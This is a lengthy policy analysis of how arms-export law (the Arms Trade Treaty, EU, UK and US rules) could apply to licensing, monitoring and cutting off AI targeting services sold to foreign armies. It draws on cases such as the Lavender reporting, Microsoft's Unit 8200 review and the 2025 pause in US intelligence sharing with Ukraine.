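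Governments disagree about what counts as knowledge. On the narrowest view, a party must be certain, or nearly certain, that the crimes will follow. Supporters cite the general rule on complicity between states, which requires a high standard of knowledge and some shared intention. In Control Arms' *Arms Trade Treaty Articles 6 & 7 Flowchart and Indicator Checklist* (2026), Lucy Richardson replies that the complicity rule assigns responsibility for crimes already committed, while Article 6 is meant to prevent them. She adds that negotiators rejected a proposal to prohibit only transfers made for the purpose of facilitating such crimes.

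Richardson suggests that officials estimate the likelihood of misuse instead of arguing about states of mind. They would look at the recipient's intent and capability, then rate the likelihood as low, medium or high. A high rating would mean refusal, and a medium one probably would too unless the government could reduce the risk further.

The ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation's *Voluntary Guide to Implementing Articles 6 & 7* (2024) compiles national practice without choosing between interpretations. In it, most responding states treat knowledge as reliable information available to them when they decide. Some also include what they should normally have known, and accept a duty to seek such information. Other participants insisted that the treaty requires actual knowledge.

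This dispute matters a great deal for a targeting service, because almost no government will know in advance that a particular army will use a list of vehicles to commit a war crime. But suppose UN investigators have documented C's artillery firing on markets, and A's diplomats spoke in the debate on their report. On the broader reading, A's licensing office can't plead ignorance on the grounds that nobody passed the report on. Richardson argues that the treaty binds the state as a whole, so the office has to collect what the other ministries know.

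### Overriding risk and diversion

If Article 6 doesn't prohibit an export, Article 7 requires the exporting state to assess it. Officials must consider whether the items would contribute to or undermine peace and security, and whether anyone could use them to commit or facilitate serious violations of the laws of war or human rights law, or acts of terrorism or organised crime. They must also take account of the risk of serious gender-based violence and violence against women and children. They then consider measures that could reduce the risks, and they must refuse the export if an "overriding risk" remains.

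The treaty doesn't define "overriding". States told the working group that they read it as a substantial, clear or high risk, or as harm that is more likely than not even after mitigation. Some said it means a risk they can't sufficiently mitigate. Under the Control Arms checklist, officials weigh likelihood against seriousness, so the risk of a less likely harm can still be overriding if the harm is grave enough. If there were a 30% chance that C's army would use the service to find refugee convoys, a government that refuses only when harm is more likely than not could grant the licence, but one that follows the checklist would probably have to refuse.

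The reference to peace and security gives governments more discretion. Varisco and colleagues cite a German government memorandum noting that a favourable view of an export's contribution to peace could offset its negative consequences. An official could use this argument to support a service that helps C defend itself against an invasion, even if C's army has a poor record.

Mitigation usually means a promise by the buyer or a training programme. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy, quoted in the voluntary guide, observed that training rarely has a visible effect until long after a government has issued the licence. A hosted service allows faster measures, because from the first day the company can refuse to process video from a particular area. It is unclear whether officials can consider these measures under Article 6. The guide limits mitigation to Article 7, whereas the Control Arms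 checklist has officials consider it before they rate the likelihood under either article. The checklist's approach seems more sensible for a technical block that prevents the use in question, because the block changes what the official can expect to happen.

Article 11 requires an exporting state to assess the risk that listed arms will be diverted to someone other than the agreed user, and to consider measures such as checking the parties or requiring certificates and assurances. With the hosted version, an officer can share a password or forward the list of targets to an allied militia, even though no equipment is shipped. Article 11 does not cover these acts, but an official assessing the service under national law should ask about them.

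### European, British and American tests

EU members assess licence applications against eight criteria, which ministers revised in April 2025. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/779* (2025), a member must refuse a licence if there is a "clear risk" that the recipient might use the technology to commit or facilitate serious violations of the laws of war. A similar rule covers internal repression and serious human rights violations. Members must also refuse if there is a clear risk that the recipient would use the technology aggressively against another country. They may consider their own and their allies' security interests, but those interests don't affect the criteria on human rights and the laws of war.

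Three other provisions matter for AI services. Members must consider the risk of "reverse engineering or unintended technology transfer", which could include an army using months of the service's answers to train its own detector. They must also apply the criteria to listed dual-use items if there are serious grounds for believing that the armed forces will be the end user. They may grant a licence only on the basis of "reliable prior knowledge of end use", which is hard to obtain when an army can upload a different kind of video every day.

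The EU's test for refusal, a "clear risk" that someone "might" misuse an item, looks like a lower bar than the treaty's "overriding risk", and an EU official drew this contrast at the treaty's working group in March 2026. The gap may be smaller in practice, because the EU states that answered the group's earlier survey said they interpret the two phrases in broadly the same way. The Council of the European Union's *User's Guide to Council Common Position 2008/944/CFSP* (2025) also leaves member states "fully entitled to apply their own interpretations".

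Britain has used its own eight criteria since December 2021. They derive from the earlier EU rules and keep the clear-risk test for serious violations of the laws of war.

American policy sets a much higher bar for refusal. In April 2025 President Trump ordered his departments to implement his 2018 memorandum on arms transfers. The memorandum rules out a transfer if the government has "actual knowledge" that the recipient will use the arms for genocide, crimes against humanity or specified war crimes. Without such knowledge, officials weigh the risk of abuses against other interests, including those of American industry. President Biden's 2023 policy had ruled out transfers when such use was "more likely than not". American statutes set further limits, for example on security assistance to governments with a consistent pattern of gross human rights violations.

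| Rules | When officials must refuse because of likely violations |
|---|---|
| **Arms Trade Treaty, Article 6** | The state knows that the recipient would use the items for the listed crimes |
| **Arms Trade Treaty, Article 7** | An overriding risk remains after mitigation |
| **European Union** | A clear risk that the recipient might commit or facilitate serious violations |
| **United Kingdom** | Much the same as the European Union |
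| **United States** | Actual knowledge that the recipient will commit the listed crimes |

### Assessing the hosted version

Suppose A is an EU member and the company's model is on A's military list. C is at war with a neighbour that invaded it. UN investigators have reported that C's air force bombed residential districts, but they have found no pattern of violations by its artillery. C is under no embargo.

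The official first has to decide whether a list of vehicles can "facilitate" a violation. It very probably can, because an army that plans strikes from the list is relying on it, even though the list itself destroys nothing. The official then considers intent and capability. An army with a hundred guns and ten analysts can fire at only as many targets as the analysts find. The service removes that limit, so the official should ask how many more strikes C could prepare and whether it has enough trained people to check them.

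If C's officers take reasonable precautions and still hit a bus that looked like a troop carrier, they may have broken no rule. But if they know the list is often wrong and fire without checking, they may be committing a serious violation. So the official needs to know how the army works as well as how accurate the model is.

The service could also help C's artillery avoid hitting civilians, for instance by replacing maps that are two days old. An official who considers the model's errors but not those of the current method might refuse a licence for a service that would save civilian lives.

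On these facts, a licence for the artillery that excludes the air force looks defensible under the EU criteria, but the official would have to be confident that the two don't share accounts. In a similar example from Control Arms, a country's army is at war and accused of violations with combat aircraft, while its customs service wants to buy small arms. Control Arms concludes that officials must still check whether the arms could be diverted to the war, even if the customs service works far from the fighting.

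### What the Lavender case suggests an assessor could ask for

The best-known public account of how an army used AI to choose targets concerns Lavender, a system the Israeli army developed itself. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the Gaza war. He had interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Lavender gave people a score, and the number of targets depended on where the army set the cut-off.

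According to the officers, the army started relying on the lists after it checked a random sample of several hundred targets by hand and found about 90% of them correct. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man.

The army denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether a person is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said its analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions. The two accounts conflict, and the army holds the records that could settle the matter.

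If the 10% error rate held for everyone marked, about 3,700 people were on the list wrongly. But a sample of 300 would leave a margin of error of roughly three percentage points either way, and a sample taken at one cut-off is little help in estimating the error rate among people added when the army lowers it. The result also depends on how the checkers defined a militant.

An assessor in A could ask the company and C's army for similar figures before granting a licence:

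- the share of vehicles on the list that turned out to be wrong, tested on footage from the area where the army will use the service, with the size of the sample and the names of the checkers;
- the score at which a vehicle goes on the list, and who can change it;
- how long officers spend on each suggestion during exercises, and how many they reject;
- the army's written procedure for confirming a target from a second source.

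These figures are easy to misread. Twenty seconds may be plenty of time to review a tank in an open field if another team has already confirmed it. Officers who never reject a suggestion may have an excellent model, or they may not be checking its suggestions. A better test would be to mix known mistakes into an exercise and count how many the officers catch. Airports do something similar by adding fake weapons to the X-ray images that security staff inspect.

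Governments seldom get detailed evidence of how another country's army plans its attacks. In September 2024 Britain suspended about 30 of some 350 licences for Israel, citing a clear risk of serious violations of international humanitarian law. It based this on the treatment of detainees and the supply of aid to Gaza. It could not reach a firm conclusion about the conduct of the fighting, partly because it lacked information such as the intended targets and the expected harm to civilians. The logs of a hosted AI service would hold some of that information.

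### Why one decision is not enough

Licensing officials decide once, before delivery, but many ways of reducing risk need long-term monitoring, as the working group's voluntary guide notes. This matters less for a rifle, which will be the same in five years, than for a hosted model, which the company can replace overnight without the army or the official noticing.

The army can also change the results by using the same model in a different place. Suppose tests show that the model recognises 95% of troop carriers and mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for troop carriers. At the front, among 100 troop carriers and 100 civilian vehicles, it would list about 95 troop carriers and one civilian vehicle. In a city with 100 troop carriers and 10,000 civilian vehicles, it would list the same 95 troop carriers and about 100 civilian vehicles, so more than half of the list would be wrong. An official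 who approved the model based on tests at the front would not have seen how much of its list would be wrong in the city.

A decision-support system can also have several uses that call for different licensing decisions. Software that matches interceptors to incoming drones can match bombers to trucks with few changes. C might sign up for the first use while its cities are under attack and turn to the second when it goes on the offensive, though the licence would still describe the same software.

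Staff habits also change in ways that no test of the model would reveal. Officers who check every suggestion in the first week may stop checking after a few hundred correct ones, especially if their commanders want more targets.

Many countries can do little to follow up after delivery. Chile told the March meeting that its checks at that stage are limited and that it relies on diplomatic contacts and the buyer's assurances, according to the ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation.

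### Reassessing a licence

Under Article 7(7) of the treaty, an exporting state that learns of new relevant information after granting an authorisation "is encouraged to reassess" it, after consulting the importing state if appropriate.

Control Arms argued at the March meeting that the provision is legally significant and not optional, and that states must apply it in good faith alongside the laws of war and human rights law. It also claimed that open-ended authorisations are inconsistent with the provision. No other delegation responded. In a briefing before the August conference, Control Arms described indefinite authorisations as common and noted that none of the working group's recommendations addressed them.

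The treaty's wording supports the opposing view. Its drafters wrote "shall" to impose a duty, as in the rule on overriding risk a few lines earlier, but "encouraged" here. EU members added a similar clause to their common rules in 2019. The user's guide says that members "may decide to reassess" a licence, although national law or an embargo can make reassessment compulsory. Exporters dislike even this clause. The law firm Steptoe warned in *EU Common Rules on the Control of Exports of Military Technology* that it creates more legal uncertainty.

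Article 7(7) by itself probably doesn't forbid open-ended licences, because a government can reassess a licence with no end date whenever it likes. But Control Arms, which reads the article as forbidding them, is right about the practical danger. The prohibition in Article 6 depends on what the state knows "at the time of authorization". If A grants a ten-year licence and learns in the second year that C is using the service to bomb hospitals, that prohibition doesn't clearly apply to the existing licence. If the licence runs for only one year, renewing it is a new authorisation, and the official has to apply Articles 6 and 7 in full. A short licence therefore turns the encouragement to reassess into something close to a duty. Other rules on a supplier state's responsibility may apply before the renewal.

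### What a licence for a hosted service could specify

A licence with detailed conditions can deal with many of these problems. The table lists terms for the worked example and shows whether export controls already contain something similar. The numbers are only illustrations.

| Condition | Example | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| **Users** | Two artillery brigades, with a personal account for each officer | **Yes** for named users: EU guidance includes a promise not to pass goods to an unauthorised user inside the country. **New** for personal accounts |
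| **Theatres** | Video from C's own territory and a strip 40 km beyond the front | **Partial**: American satellite licences allow limits by area, and in 2024 the United States restricted where in Russia Ukraine could fire American missiles |
| **Functions** | Detecting and ranking military vehicles, but not people or buildings | **Partial**: buyers often promise to keep to a declared use, but the company would block other uses technically |
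| **Updates** | Fresh approval for new types of target or a link to weapons | **Partial**: missile controls forbid the recipient to modify items without consent |
| **Settings** | A minimum score for listing a vehicle | **None known** |
| **Human review** | A second source for each target, and regular tests with known errors | **None known** for the procedure; EU guidance includes a general promise to obey the laws of war |
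| **Records** | Logs of users, places, results and approvals, kept for ten years | **Partial**: the treaty requires states to keep export records for ten years, but not logs of use |
| **Expiry** | One year, with renewal after a review of the logs | **Yes**: American export licences for military items normally last four years, and individual British ones usually two |
| **Suspension** | Automatic if the company breaks the same condition twice | **Partial**: Britain has suspended companies' use of general licences for repeated breaches |

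In 2008 the UK government formalised the suspension of open general licences for companies that inspectors found breaking the same rule on consecutive visits. This precedent concerned exporters' paperwork and conduct, not how foreign armies behaved.

The condition on updates is the hardest to write. If every change needs approval, C's army could spend three months with an outdated model that makes more mistakes because it no longer recognises the enemy's repainted vehicles. American medical device regulators let a manufacturer describe planned changes to an AI product in advance, along with the tests each change must pass, and then make those changes without a new application. A licensing office could similarly let the company retrain the model on new footage as long as the model still passes an agreed test, but require approval before it starts to identify people.

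Most of the other conditions are easier to enforce on the hosted version than on ordinary arms sales. A promise by C's army depends on the army keeping it, but a licence binds the company under A's law, and the company can enforce the limits without asking anyone in C. The army could still get round some limits, for example by removing the location data from a video, so the company would have to reject files that don't show where they come from.

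In the installed version, most of the conditions are again only promises, except for an expiry date built into the software. In the analyst version, the company's staff see each request and can refuse it, so the conditions are easier to apply, but the reports can still go to a unit that isn't on the list.

Conditions like these also cost money and may drive buyers away. An army at war may not let a foreign company record every target it considers, and could turn to a supplier in a country with looser rules. A government could ease this objection by letting an allied official inspect the logs inside C, or by withholding details of current operations for a few months. Either measure would weaken the reassessment the logs are meant to support.

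## Monitoring how the service is used

Licence conditions on users, places and functions are worth little unless someone checks compliance after the service starts. Governments use the term end-use monitoring for checks after delivery that the agreed user is using a transfer for the agreed purpose. They developed it for weapons, and officials do much of it by visiting storerooms.

### How officials check weapons

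American law requires a monitoring programme that gives "reasonable assurance", as far as practicable, that recipients keep to the terms on use, transfer and security. The Pentagon's Golden Sentry programme covers sales between governments, and the State Department's Blue Lantern programme covers companies' licensed sales.

DSCA's *End Use Monitoring*, a manual chapter from the Pentagon agency that runs the Golden Sentry monitoring programme, sets two levels of checking. At the routine level, American military staff at embassies must record at least one observation every quarter, usually while visiting a base for another reason. GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, describes one official who noticed markings on American vehicles suggesting that the recipient's army had passed them to an unauthorised unit.

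Staff make an enhanced check of sensitive items every year, inspecting the security of the storage site and counting the items by serial number. One official told GAO that he always looked at the seals on missile containers and examined the missile for tampering if a seal was broken. Since 2022 the Pentagon has let armies in hostile environments do the count themselves and report the result.

Blue Lantern staff check buyers and deliveries before the State Department grants a licence, before shipment and afterwards. In the 2025 fiscal year they began more than 390 checks in 82 countries, up from 292 in 70 countries the year before. Of the more than 350 cases they closed, 27% had unfavourable results, and the most common reason was that the foreign party refused to cooperate (*Defense export checks find compliance improvements*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg).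 The year before, 123 of 341 cases, or 36%, had unfavourable results (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Defense export checks find continued problems*). These percentages don't show how common misuse is, because officials use a watch list to help choose which exports to check. The State Department handles more than 20,000 licence applications a year, so it checks only a small share.

Germany began post-shipment visits on a trial basis after a cabinet decision in July 2015, mainly for small arms sold to governments outside the EU and NATO. The buyer consents to visits in its end-use certificate before Germany issues the licence. Officials from BAFA, the licensing office, later ask to see the weapons and compare the serial numbers with the delivery papers. They made their first visit in 2017, to India, and only a few a year after that. Officials can tell from these visits whether the buyer still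 has the weapons, but not whom they have been used against.

### What the auditors found

The American programmes have the same weakness. GAO found in 2022 that the Pentagon had not designed its checks to detect an army using weapons for unauthorised purposes. GAO asked the Pentagon to evaluate the problem, and as of September 2024, officials were still working with the State Department on a study.

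When possible violations are discovered, the follow-up is poor. By February 2025 the Pentagon was tracking 158 possible violations. Its staff had learned of 12 from news reports or social media, and foreign governments had reported 15 themselves. The State Department had reported three violations to Congress since 2019, and could not show that it had assessed whether most of the others met the criteria for reporting. GAO examined 12 incidents, each with a different foreign partner, and found that the United States had approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to those partners while the incidents were under investigation.

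In one of the 12 cases, State investigated whether a foreign partner was misusing an aircraft and found no violation, because the sale agreement had never clearly limited what the aircraft was for. A licence for an AI service could have the same gap. If it describes a targeting service only as software for defence, an official who finds the service ranking apartment blocks as targets may have no restriction to enforce.

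The Pentagon has told senators that monitoring how armies use American weapons in operations is "not feasible". Vote Smart's *Warren, Sanders, Lee Call on Departments of Defense and State* reproduces its reasons, which were the volume of weapons, too few staff, no access to combat zones and the danger to its personnel. Checking records on a supplier's server doesn't require entering a combat zone or put personnel in danger, but volume and too few staff are still obstacles.

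Even keeping count of supplied items is hard in wartime. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring in Israel* (2025) examined the sensitive items that the United States had supplied to Israel. By November 2024 the Pentagon had records for only 44% of them, down from 69% before the war in Gaza (Noury, 2025, *Over $13 billion in US military aid to Israel improperly tracked*). Auditors attributed much of the decline to staff shortages. Early audits in Ukraine also criticised the tracking, but later ones found marked improvement after the United States added staff and expanded its checks (The Intercept, 2025).

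### Whether the programmes cover AI

On paper, both American programmes cover services. Golden Sentry's routine checks apply to all defence services sold between governments, and the State Department regulation in CustomsMobile's *End-use monitoring* puts every licensed export of services under Blue Lantern. If A is the United States and the targeting model is on the munitions list, one programme or the other should therefore cover the hosted version.

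In practice, officials have little guidance or data to help them monitor services. DSCA's report on items for routine checks names tanks, aircraft, warships, bombs and rifles, and groups everything else under "other systems". For licensed services, GAO's *Export Controls* found in 2023 that State lacked readily available data. Without an easy way to list the services it has approved, an office will struggle to choose which ones to check.

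In May 2026, DSCA's *Enhanced End Use Monitoring Criteria SAMM Chapter 8 Update* set new criteria for the stricter level of checking. Officials now consider whether the loss of an item would reveal critical technology or compromise the encryption inside it, and whether terrorists could easily carry and hide it. The installed version might qualify, since an enemy who stole the model could study it. But all the criteria concern someone else getting hold of the item, so an army's use of a well-guarded targeting service to attack civilians would not meet any of them. A second update that year, DSCA's *Chapter 8 End Use Monitoring Administrative and Clarification Updates*, clarified wording without changing policy.

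Only Pentagon cardholders can see the list of items under enhanced monitoring, so an AI product may already be on it without the public knowing. DSCA can also impose extra controls on a single sale at the buyer's expense, and it gives electronic monitoring as an example. That power could support a requirement to keep usage logs. No government is known to have used such a power to have its officials read the logs of a military AI service.

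### What a hosted service can record

Suppose an officer in C uses the hosted version to check a road behind the front.

1. The officer signs in. The service records the account, the time, the device and the network address, which gives a rough location.
2. The officer uploads forty minutes of drone video. The service records the size of the file, and often the place and time of filming, because many drones write these into the video.
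3. The model runs. The service records which version ran, for how long and in which data centre, if only to work out the bill.
4. The service sends back nine vehicles with positions and scores, and can keep a copy.
5. The officer accepts six and rejects three. The service records these choices only if the officer makes them in the supplier's program. If the army copies the list onto its own map, the trail ends at step 4.
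6. The artillery fires, or it doesn't. The service records nothing.

An official can learn a good deal from these records, even without the video or the list. If one officer accepts 400 suggestions in two hours, that is an average of 18 seconds each. If the licence covers two brigades and sign-ins start coming from a town where neither is based, someone should ask why.

The R Street Institute, a free-market American think tank, argued after the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models that hosted AI lacks everything end-use monitoring relies on, because there is no inventory to count and no site to visit. The supplier may know only an email address, a network address and the answers on a registration form, and a user can fake a location with cheap software. That is a fair description of a public chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, but a supplier whose customer is one army can give each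 officer a physical security key and accept connections only from the army's own network.

The larger difficulty is that the supplier may be unable to read its customer's data, or may have promised not to. The army can encrypt its stored video with keys kept on its own hardware. The service then needs a key from the army each time it opens a file, so the model still works, but the supplier's staff can't read the file once the army stops releasing the key. Processors that encrypt a running program's memory block only the cloud provider's access, so the software provider could still write its program to keep a copy of the data.

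Privacy terms restrict monitoring even when a supplier has the technical means to do it. Cloud companies promise business customers not to read their files, and few banks or hospitals would sign up otherwise. An army can ask for the same promise.

Classification adds a legal barrier. If C classifies its footage, only people with C's security clearance may see it, and a cleared employee could be committing a crime by telling the company what the army is doing. An official from A would face the same barrier unless the two governments had agreed to share the material.

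Privacy regulators are unlikely to fill the gap. Privacy International's *Data and Privacy in Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) points out that national data protection laws often exempt defence, and that the EU's AI Act has a similar exclusion. The act requires high-risk AI systems to keep automatic logs, but systems used only for military purposes are exempt.

| | Hosted version | Installed version | Analyst version |
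|---|---|---|---|
| **Users and places** | Supplier records accounts and network addresses | Only the army has records | Supplier knows which office sent the video, but not who read the report |
| **Amount of use** | Supplier's billing and storage records | Supplier can guess from support requests | Invoices and staff hours |
| **Video** | Supplier can read it while the model runs, unless encryption or the contract prevents this | Stays in C | Supplier's staff watch it |
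| **Results** | Supplier can keep a copy | Stay in C | Supplier keeps the reports |
| **Officers' choices** | Recorded if officers work in the supplier's program | Recorded, if at all, on the army's servers | Supplier doesn't see them |
| **What an official from A could check** | Supplier's logs, without going to C | The army's servers, if C agrees to a visit | Supplier's files and staff |

The analyst version may be the easiest to monitor, because the company's analysts have seen the video and can answer questions about it. But they don't know what the army did with their reports.

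### Microsoft and Unit 8200

The fullest public record of a supplier investigating a military customer's use of its cloud concerns Microsoft and Israel's defence ministry. In May 2025 Microsoft confirmed that it sold the ministry cloud and AI services. It denied that anyone had used its tools to harm civilians in Gaza, citing an internal review and the work of an outside firm, according to *Microsoft confirms it provides cloud & artificial services to Israeli Defence Ministry* (2025), a news report on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's site. Microsoft also acknowledged that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' cloud services.

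On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, had been storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud platform since 2022. Intelligence sources told them that the unit did not have the capacity to store a whole population's calls itself. According to Lawfare's summary of the findings, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025. Microsoft denied knowing what kind of data it was (The New Arab's *Israel stored mass surveillance of Palestinians on Microsoft's European servers* (2025)). Sources also said that the unit had used the calls to identify bombing targets, to blackmail or detain people, and to justify killings after the fact (Arab News' *Israel’s Unit 8200 used Microsoft cloud* (2025)).

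Microsoft announced a new review on 15 August. *Summary of 2025 External Investigation Follow Up* describes an internal review directed by lawyers, with an outside law firm gathering further facts. On 25 September the company's president reported the first results to employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025). He wrote that Microsoft had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions to cloud storage and AI.

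Smith said the investigators read Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They did not open the ministry's files, because the company does not access customers' content in this kind of investigation. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources "had information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

Journalists prompted the finding, and Microsoft's records then confirmed part of it. The company presumably already had the storage figures, since it billed for the space, but size alone proves little about what was stored. 11,500 terabytes could hold about 200 million hours of phone calls at ordinary audio quality, around five million hours of high-definition drone video, or backups of every office computer in the ministry. The emails and messages of the employees who worked with the unit may have revealed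 more than the billing records did, but nobody seems to have reviewed them with this question in mind until the newspaper asked.

The cut-off came about three years after the unit reportedly started using the platform, and 50 days after the article. Smith wrote that it did not affect Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel, and Amnesty International noted that, by the company's own account, Microsoft still supplied the ministry with other products, including for security and military purposes. Sources told the Guardian that the unit had moved the calls out of the Netherlands in early August, within days of the first article, and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. If so, Microsoft disabled storage that the unit had already emptied of the recordings, and a customer who hears of an investigation can remove the evidence before anyone asks for it.

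Microsoft published little more for months. On 7 May 2026 five rights groups, including the American digital rights organisation EFF, asked it to release the full findings. Soon afterwards the press reported that Microsoft had fired the head of its Israeli business, and EFF complained that the public had to infer the connection with the inquiry.

In June 2026 Microsoft said it had finished the inquiry and that its "factual findings remain the same" (Arab News' *Microsoft to tighten human rights controls*). It promised to review contracts related to national security more strictly before signing them (The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance*, 2026), and to review how it oversees security clearances in some countries outside the United States. The second measure suggests Microsoft was worried that employees who hold a foreign government's clearance may know things they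 can't report to head office.

Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy* reports that the company will periodically review whether customers comply with its acceptable use policy, especially in conflict zones, and will let employees raise concerns anonymously. The anonymous channel may be more useful than the periodic reviews if Microsoft keeps its rule against opening customers' files. Other companies have done less. EFF wrote to Google and Amazon about similar concerns, and neither gave a substantive answer.

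### Whether services are easier to monitor than weapons

In principle, a hosted service is easier to monitor than missiles, because officials can read its logs to see what the army asked for, without travelling to a war. A supplier may still know little about how its service is used if it provides only storage and general AI tools, as Microsoft did. Microsoft said it had learned from a newspaper what the data was, after storing it for three years. A company that runs a targeting model is in a much better position to know what its customer is doing, because it has to process the video to return a list of vehicles.

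One objection is that an army reluctant to let a foreign company record its targets will be even less willing to show those records to a foreign government, which might leak them or use them as leverage. The Polish ministry has insisted that Palantir will have no access to its data, which suggests that buyers feel strongly about who sees their data.

Armies that buy American weapons already accept some scrutiny. The standard terms require them to permit observation and supply information about use. American law also requires sale agreements for items on the munitions list to preserve the government's right to verify "credible reports" of unauthorised use. A log could work similarly. The supplier would seal it with two keys, one held by each government, and the governments would open the entries for a particular day and place only after a credible report of an unlawful attack. In the meantime,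 A would receive only totals, such as the number of users and the share of suggestions they rejected. C could still refuse to hand over its key, but A would then have a clear reason to suspend the service.

Another objection is that a log doesn't show what the army did with a recommendation. It can show that the model listed a troop carrier at a crossroads at 14:05 and that an officer accepted it, but not whether a shell landed there at 14:20 or who died. Logs are much better for investigating an attack than for discovering one. If UN investigators report that artillery hit a bus at that crossroads, the log can show whether the bus was on the list, what confidence score the model gave it and how long the officer spent reviewing the entry. If the bus isn't in the log, that doesn't clear the army, which may have found the bus by other means.

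The strongest objection to monitoring is the number of staff it would require. If one brigade received 1,000 suggestions a day, an official who spent two minutes on each would need about 12,000 hours a year, which is full-time work for six or seven people. Reading a random 1% would take about 120 hours, but if ten of the year's suggestions were seriously wrong, the sample would have only about a one in ten chance of including any of them. The supplier could instead program the service to flag certain requests, such as video from a city outside the licensed area, and officials could read only those. The officials would need to know the region and the army well enough to tell a violation from a mistake.

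Nobody in the American programmes currently has the job of reading a hosted service's logs. A government might hesitate to create that job, because what it learned from the logs could make it more responsible for what the army using the service does. Until some government does, the people most likely to notice misuse are the supplier's employees and the journalists they talk to.

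## Cutting off a service after delivery

Suppose the logs or UN investigators show that C's artillery has been using the service to fire on a town. State A can revoke the licence and the company can revoke access, and each can act without the other. Once a missile has been delivered, State A can only revoke the licence, which stops the next shipment but doesn't disable the missile.

### Legal revocation

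The simplest legal step is to suspend the licence. American regulations let the State Department suspend or revoke a licence for military items without prior notice when it thinks this is necessary for foreign policy or national security. For the hosted version, a suspension takes effect at the next upload, because the company supplies the service afresh each time an officer uploads a video. It has less effect on the installed version, because the company finished its main delivery long ago and the suspension covers only repairs, retraining and new models.

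An embargo applies to every company under the government's authority, and it can cover services that never needed a licence. But it takes longer to impose in the EU, where member states must agree unanimously, and it may exempt existing contracts. The EU's arms embargo on Russia exempted contracts signed before 1 August 2014. Under similar terms, an army that bought a five-year subscription that July could have kept it until 2019.

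A government can also send an order to one company, as the US Commerce Department did to Anthropic in June 2026, though lawyers dispute whether that order was legal. If the government supplies the service itself, it can stop doing so. All of these steps bind only people under A's authority, and the army of C breaks no law of its own country by continuing to run a model it already has.

### The technical means

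The company can close the army's accounts in minutes by disabling its logins, and the next upload then fails. In the hosted version, others can also cut off the service, which the army may not have expected. The cloud provider can close the company's own account, and state B can order the provider to do so. Closing accounts does not affect an installed copy.

**Expiring licence keys** are the main way to disable an installed copy. The program reads a small file that the supplier has digitally signed, checks its expiry date against the clock, and does not run after that date. The supplier cuts the army off by not sending the next file. With 90-day keys, the army would keep the service for another 45 days on average after A's decision, and for 90 at worst. Keys that expire sooner shorten this delay, but the army must fetch new files more often, perhaps during a siege.

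An army can get around an expiry check by setting back the clock on an isolated server or having an engineer delete the check. The supplier can make this harder by encrypting the model and having a tamper-resistant chip with its own clock release the decryption key. The supplier has to build in any such mechanism before delivery, because afterwards the army would have to install an update that lets the supplier cut off its service.

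**Withholding updates** works slowly. If the enemy repaints or replaces 5% of its vehicles each month, after a year about 46% of them will look different from the ones a vehicle-recognition model was trained on, unless the army using the model retrains it. A general language model used for planning may remain useful for years without any update.

**Stopping data feeds** affects all three versions, but only if the service depends on data that the supplier or its government provides. The service in the worked example doesn't, because C's army films its own video. A foreign army running a system like Maven on its own servers might get its satellite images from American companies. The feed can stop within minutes, but the effect grows over hours or days as the last images go out of date.

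| Means | Time to take effect | Hosted version | Installed version | Analyst version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Closing accounts** | Minutes | Ends the service | No effect | Company stops sending reports |
| **Expiring keys** | Up to the length of the key | Unnecessary | Ends the service, if the supplier built it in and the army can't remove it | Unnecessary |
| **Withholding updates** | Weeks to years | Possible, but closing accounts is faster | Results get worse | Little use |
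| **Stopping data feeds** | Hours to days | Only if the service needs the supplier's data | Only if the army needs outside data | Only if the analysts need outside data |

A supplier could also make the model less accurate without telling the army. That would be the most dangerous method, because officers who still trust the model's list may fire at the wrong vehicles. A licence should require any cut-off to be visible to the people using the service.

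To cut off one customer without affecting the others, a supplier also has to be able to separate its users. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* recounts that Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in June 2026, so an order about foreigners ended access for everyone. Ordinary arms can raise the same problem. When Britain suspended licences for Israel in September 2024, it exempted parts for the F-35 fighter that went into a shared international pool, saying it couldn't stop Israel's share without disrupting the whole fleet. A company that gives each army its own accounts and its own copy of the service avoids this problem.

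### The pause in American support for Ukraine

In the best-documented case of a government cutting off a military information service in wartime, the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week in 2025. President Trump and President Zelensky had quarrelled publicly in the Oval Office on 28 February. The United States then halted military aid, and the director of the CIA confirmed the intelligence cutoff on 5 March.

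Ukrainian forces next lost access to satellite images from the American company Maxar, on 6 March, a Ukrainian military source told ABC News (Seyler, 2025). The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon agency that buys the images, said it had suspended access to its image portal "in accordance with the Administration's directive on support to Ukraine". *Maxar confirms US government blocked Ukrainian access to satellite data* (Euromaidan Press, 2025) reports that users received a notice that their accounts were blocked "due to an administrative request".

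Reports differ on how far the order went. The Ukrainian outlet Militarnyi wrote that the State Department had forbidden American companies to give Ukraine satellite data. *US Temporary Withdrawal of Intelligence Support to Ukraine*, an analysis by the private intelligence firm Grey Dynamics, also describes a block on companies. Maxar told the Kyiv Independent that the limits applied only to images shared through US government programmes and that nothing had changed for its other customers. The agency's statement matches Maxar's account, so the United States probably didn't revoke any export licence. It closed accounts on a portal it paid for, which requires no legal finding about the user's conduct.

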